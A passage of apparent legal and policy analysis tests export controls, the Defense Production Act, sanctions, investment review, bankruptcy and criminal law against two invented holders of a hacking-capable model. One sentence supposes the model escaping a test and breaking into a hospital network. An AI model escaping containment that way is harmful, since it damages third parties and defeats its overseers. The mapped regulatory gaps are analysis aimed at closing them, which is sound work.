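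Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so Trump's opposition could reduce the compact to a few general sentences. The G20's main attraction is still its membership, because a compact that both Washington and Beijing accepted would cover the governments of nearly all the leading developers.

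### Do promises without enforcement change anything?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content of the Paris Call, but he told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards for the industry have not worked before.

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence against him. In 2024 the companies volunteered to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. By January 2026 California's SB 53 required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and New York and the EU's code of practice have similar provisions. Three months before the summit, a California senator had introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols, so Seoul was not the only cause. But once companies had written these documents voluntarily, they could hardly argue that a law requiring them was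 unworkable.

The laws made companies' promise to disclose compulsory, but not their harder promise to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot control. A company whose framework is vague about stopping has accepted only a vague duty to stop. Legislators may continue to adopt the promises that companies find easiest to keep.

A public promise can also have legal consequences before any legislature acts on it. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. According to AI Central, the agency disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosure and containment practices. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could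 therefore face legal action, although the accord's loose wording would make most other breaches hard to prove.

Whether anyone checks compliance may matter more than whether a rule is formally binding. Resolution 1540 is binding, but a state can comply only on paper for years. The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, are not binding, but its members and partner bodies assess one another's laws and publish a "grey list" of countries that fall short. Banks become warier of those countries, and many governments have passed stricter laws to get off the list. Private banks around the world now check their customers partly because of these standards.

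A similar system for AI could assess whether each government knows which companies hold dangerous models and how well those companies protect them. If a country did badly, others might restrict its companies' sales, much as Macron has suggested. This would put pressure on Anthropic or Moonshot, which want foreign customers, but hardly any on a person who has downloaded a model and has nothing to sell.

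## Two private holders tested against every instrument

The two holders in this section are invented. Harrow is a company in Denver with 40 employees, all US citizens. It trained a model that is very good at breaking into computers, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations and money from American investors. The model runs on Harrow's own servers, and nobody outside the company uses it. Marta is a programmer in Recife, Brazil. She downloaded an open-weight model from a Chinese company, trained it further on thousands of exploits, and keeps the result on a computer at home.

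Several instruments constrain neither holder. Harrow's model falls below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the American AI statutes, and neither holder offers anything in the EU. Neither signed the White House accord or the Paris Call. Resolution 1540 doesn't cover hacking tools, and American secrecy law mostly covers the government's own information. Harrow could submit its model to the NSA's testing scheme but doesn't have to.

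### Harrow from training to theft

| Event | Export controls | Defense Production Act | Sanctions law (IEEPA) | Foreign investment review | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the model | No | Government can demand information | No | No | No |
| Keeping it | No | Information and inspection | No | No | No |
| Using it in-house | No | Priority order possible, but contestable | No | No | Only if staff break into someone's system |
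| Hiring a foreign researcher | Deemed export, often without a licence | Information | Doubtful | No | No |
| Renting servers abroad | Export, often without a licence | Information | Possible, but weights may be exempt | No | No |
| Giving a partner access | Only if the partner is foreign, and unsettled | Information | Only if the partner is foreign | No | Only if Harrow knowingly helps with a crime |
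| Being bought by a foreign investor | When the buyer receives the weights | Information | Possible | President can block the deal | No |
| Going bankrupt | Only for a foreign buyer | Information from the trustee | Only for a foreign buyer | Only for a foreign buyer | No |
| Suffering a theft | No duty on Harrow | Information afterwards | Sanctions on a foreign thief | No | Against the thief |

Export law has nothing to restrict while Harrow trains, keeps and uses the model in-house. BIS could send Harrow an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but a company with no foreign staff or customers could comply without changing anything.

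If Harrow hires an Indian researcher who opens the weights, that is a deemed export. It probably needs no licence, because BIS removed weights from its control list in November. Harrow's notes on how to develop new exploits are riskier to share, since that technology is still on the list. Whether Harrow needs a licence for them depends on the researcher's nationality and on the exception for ordinary security work.

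Renting servers in Iceland raises a similar issue. Under the EAR, sending technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, nobody else gets the key, and the sender avoids storing it in certain countries. This would cover a backup, but Harrow has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Doing so in Iceland would be an export, though probably still one that needs no licence.

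The data centre may set its own conditions. Mayer Brown (2026) describes chip export licences that require the applicant to check that a customer selling AI as a service will not transfer model weights without disclosing it. Harrow's rental contract might contain a similar clause.

An American partner could use Harrow's model without any export taking place. With a foreign partner, access alone might count as an export, a question the June order left open.

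### Orders under the Defense Production Act

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic let the military use its models on the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) note that the government then put a security designation on the company. It did not issue a DPA order, so the dispute produced no ruling on how the Act applies to an AI model.

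Title I of the Act contains its main powers to compel. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can make a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other work. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and set the conditions. Both powers require only that the president think the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president needs a stricter finding, that a material is scarce and essential, to control its general distribution in the civilian market, but Harrow's model isn't on any market.

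The Pentagon could therefore order Harrow to search a fighter jet's software for flaws. But *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points to a regulation that lets a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Harrow supplies nothing, so it has a better defence than Anthropic, which already sells its models.

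The Commerce Department can override the regulation, but Harrow would then argue that the Act does not let the government push a company into a new line of business. Some agencies believe the Act allows this. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this. The major questions doctrine would also help Harrow.

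Using the Act to stop Harrow's work would be harder still, because the Act's powers are mainly for getting things made and delivered. The Institute for Law & AI describes two indirect methods. The government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. In Harrow's case, officials might order enough defence work to fill its servers, leaving no capacity for hacking. The Institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I, and a judge might well treat such an order as a ban rather than a purchase.

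The president could not use the Act to take the weights either. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without a statute authorising it.

### Questions under the same Act

The DPA's power to gather information is much more useful against Harrow. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president require reports from "any person", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

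President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on this power, which could also help regulators find out whom to ask. BIS could require chip sellers to list everyone who had bought more than a few hundred advanced chips, then send each buyer a questionnaire. Harrow would have to disclose that it had a hacking model, but if it had never tested the model's abilities, it would have little to report about them.

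Harrow's best legal argument would be that the DPA lets officials collect information only for the Act's own purposes, not to supervise AI companies permanently. The Institute observes that past surveys covered an industry at one point in time, whereas Biden wanted continuing reports. Even so, it found the main public arguments against his order legally dubious. A one-off survey would probably survive a legal challenge. Inspectors would probably need a warrant to enter without Harrow's consent, because the Supreme Court has required one for most workplace inspections since 1978.

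Congress has to keep renewing the DPA. Most of its powers seem due to lapse on 11 December 2026, the date in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). That text was part of a stopgap funding package, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Representative Joe Courtney expects Congress to extend the stopgap into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. The DPA may be extended with it. If the DPA lapsed, officials could still demand information for two years.

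A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the new condition might not restrain them much.

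### IEEPA and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main statute behind US sanctions. The president can use it only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then allows the president to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" various transactions with a foreign connection. The statute also covers property in which a foreigner has an interest.

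As long as Harrow has only American owners, staff and partners, IEEPA gives the president almost nothing to regulate. But the statute lets the president regulate the "holding" and "use" of property in which a foreigner has any interest, so one German investor might expose Harrow to something close to a possession rule. Harrow would reply that the investor owns part of the company, not part of its weights. The statute also lets the president demand sworn reports about property in which a foreigner has an interest.

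If Harrow sold its weights or offered access abroad, the president could try to prohibit the sale or make it conditional on a safety evaluation. The main obstacle is an exemption for "informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 so that sanctions would not stop Americans from exchanging books, films and similar works with people in hostile countries. Congress later extended the exemption to any format.

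The exemption helped TikTok in 2020, when a federal court in Washington blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban downloads of the app. The court treated users' data and videos as informational materials. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) concludes that IEEPA's use against trade in data is legally uncertain.

Weights are a harder case than videos because, although people can copy and send them as digital files, nobody reads them to learn anything. The Institute considers the question open. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion LegalTech argued in its abandoned lawsuit that Fable 5 was exempt. The government would probably have more success restricting access, because its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

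The exemption also has an exception for exports already subject to certain other controls. Until November, the government could have cited the entry for model weights. BIS deleted that entry, which may have made the weights harder to restrict under IEEPA too.

### Foreign investment review

Suppose a foreign company offers to buy Harrow. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can examine any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. It can negotiate conditions or recommend that the president block the deal or, if it has already closed, undo it. The president can do either only after finding credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security and concluding that other laws are inadequate to deal with the danger.

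Harrow would have little chance in court because the statute shields the president's decision from judicial review. However, a federal appeals court held in 2014, in a case about Chinese-owned wind farms, that the buyer must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. The president's power is part of the DPA, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the provisions that do not expire with the rest of the act.

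Smaller investments are easier to arrange without a review. CFIUS can examine a minority stake that comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets, but mainly if the company works with critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure. Critical technologies are largely items on the export control lists. Because model weights are no longer listed, a foreign fund might buy 10 per cent of Harrow and a seat on its board outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, unless one of the hacking-tool entries covers the model.

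When CFIUS does have jurisdiction, it can demand more than almost any other agency in this example. It could let the sale proceed only if Harrow kept the weights in the United States, restricted who could read them and admitted inspectors. Harrow had no such duties while Americans owned all of it, although its model was just as dangerous then.

### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations and certain electronic devices. The president must first proclaim that a war, a threat of war or a national emergency exists, and consider the step necessary for national security or defence. The devices must be able to emit radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

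Servers emit faint radio waves in that range, so the government could argue that the section lets it switch off Harrow's machines. But the navigation wording dates from 1951, when Congress worried that Soviet bombers might follow radio signals to American cities. A server rack in Denver could not guide an aircraft from five miles away. The Institute thinks officials are unlikely to make this argument and that a court would probably reject it quickly.

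The government would have a stronger case if Harrow's computers formed part of a communications network, because section 606(d) lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. But Harrow has no customers and could disconnect its model from the internet, so its computers probably wouldn't count as such a facility.

### What happens to the weights in a bankruptcy

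If Harrow files for liquidation, a court-supervised trustee takes control of its property. The trustee would normally advertise the weights, let serious bidders examine the model under confidentiality agreements, and ask a judge to approve the best offer. The judge mainly considers whether the sale makes business sense and whether the process was fair to creditors.

Officials could object at the hearing to an American buyer with poor security, but they would have no clear legal ground without a statute on who may hold such a model. CFIUS could review a foreign bid, as it did when the Chinese company Wanxiang bought A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker, in 2013. A123's military business went to an American buyer instead. Harrow would be harder to split this way because the model's dangerous ability is in the same weights as its other abilities.

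Bankruptcy law makes some allowance for sensitive assets. When a company sells customers' personal data in breach of its privacy policy, the judge must generally have an independent ombudsman examine the sale. In 2025 an ombudsman examined the sale of genetic data held by 23andMe, a DNA-testing company. Congress could create a similar role for model weights, perhaps with access to classified advice about bidders.

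The weights might also leave without a sale. A lender who had financed the servers could repossess them with the weights still on the drives, or the trustee could abandon equipment that cost more to store than it was worth. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. That case involved oil contaminated with toxic chemicals, which environmental law already covered. No equivalent law covers weights, so the ruling would do little to stop a trustee from abandoning them.

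Confidentiality agreements would still bind Harrow's former employees, but the right to enforce those agreements would probably pass to whoever bought the weights.

### What criminal law adds

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, but not possession of a model that could carry out an attack. Harrow's staff can use the model to attack the company's own test machines and search open-source code for flaws without telling anyone what they find.

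One federal offence does cover possession. Since 1968 it has been a crime to possess a device that one knows is primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications, if the device has travelled or will travel across state lines. In 2014 prosecutors used the same section against the seller of StealthGenie, an app for spying on phones. Harrow's model can do far more than intercept messages, so it would be hard to prove that it is primarily useful for secret interception.

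Criminal law also deals poorly with accidents. If the model escaped a test and broke into a hospital's network without any employee intending it, prosecutors would struggle to show that a person had intentionally accessed the network. The hospital could sue Harrow for negligence, but a company with 40 employees might not be able to pay for the damage.

A thief who copied the weights would commit several crimes, including theft of trade secrets. The trade secrets statute applies only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which gives Harrow some incentive to guard its model. Federal law also lets the president sanction foreigners who knowingly benefit from significant cyber-espionage against American technology. None of these measures would recover the copy, and Harrow would have no general federal duty to report the theft.

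### Marta and the downloaded model

Most of the powers that could affect Harrow depend on its being in the United States. Marta is in Brazil, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

| Event | US export controls | US sanctions | Brazilian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the model | No, the original weights are published | No | Crime only if she builds it for break-ins |
| Keeping it | No | Possible, but she keeps the weights | No |
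| Using it at home | No | After an attack | Crime if she breaks into a device |
| Hiring a foreign researcher | Only for an American doing certain work | Americans could not work for her once sanctioned | No |
| Renting servers abroad | Rarely | American providers would have to drop her | No |
| Giving a partner access | Probably not | Would bar American partners, with a possible exemption | Crime if she means to enable break-ins |
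| Selling to a foreign investor | No | Would bar American buyers, with a possible exemption | No general security review |
| Going bankrupt | No | Would bar American buyers, with a possible exemption | Creditors may take her computers |
| Suffering a theft | No | Possible against the thief | Crime by the thief |

Marta's version of the model is private, so it no longer counts as published. But she made it in Brazil from weights that were outside the EAR, and BIS has repealed the rule that extended US jurisdiction to large models trained abroad on American chips. BIS could write to American companies that deal with Marta, but it has almost no way to make her apply for a licence.

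If Marta hired an American, the US government would have a limited way to intervene. Under the EAR, Americans need a licence to support certain activities anywhere in the world, including the work of some countries' military intelligence services. The Institute notes that "support" covers any work the American knows may assist such an activity. An American researcher would need a licence to help Marta build a tool for Russian military intelligence, but not to help her look for bugs in Brazilian banking apps.

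Her rented computers are a better target. An American cloud company can close her account, and BIS proposed in January 2024 that such companies verify their foreign customers and report those who might train an advanced model for hacking. The proposal focused on large training runs, though, and Marta's extra training is unlikely to stand out because it might take only a few dozen chips for a week. She could finish before anyone looked, and after that she would need only her own machine.

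Sanctions would do more. The president could freeze any property she has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with her, which would cut her off from American cloud services and many dollar payments. The existing emergency order on foreign hacking, from 2015, is aimed at people involved in harmful activity, not those who merely have a tool. A new order could cover possession alone, but it could not make her delete a file in Recife. The exemption for informational materials might even protect an American who downloaded a copy from her.

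Marta's nationality and address matter more than the strength of her model. In Germany, she would probably need a licence to sell her version privately to a buyer outside the EU, because she modified it to generate exploits. She might also have duties under the AI Act if she put it on the market. But under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and Marta used a tiny fraction of that.

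Acquisition, insolvency and theft work differently when the holder is a person. A foreign company can buy a copy of the weights from Marta or offer her a job, and CFIUS has no jurisdiction because she is not an American business. If she became insolvent, a creditor might seize her computer and resell it without knowing what was on the drive. If someone stole a copy, she might never notice, and she would have little reason to tell the police about a tool she had kept secret.

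That leaves Brazil's penal code, which punishes breaking into other people's devices and making or distributing programs intended for that purpose. Prosecutors could charge Marta with the second offence before any attack, but they would have to prove her intent, and she could say she built the model to find and report flaws. Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing citizens born there, so if Marta attacked a hospital in Texas, American prosecutors would have to persuade Brazil to try her or wait for her to travel.
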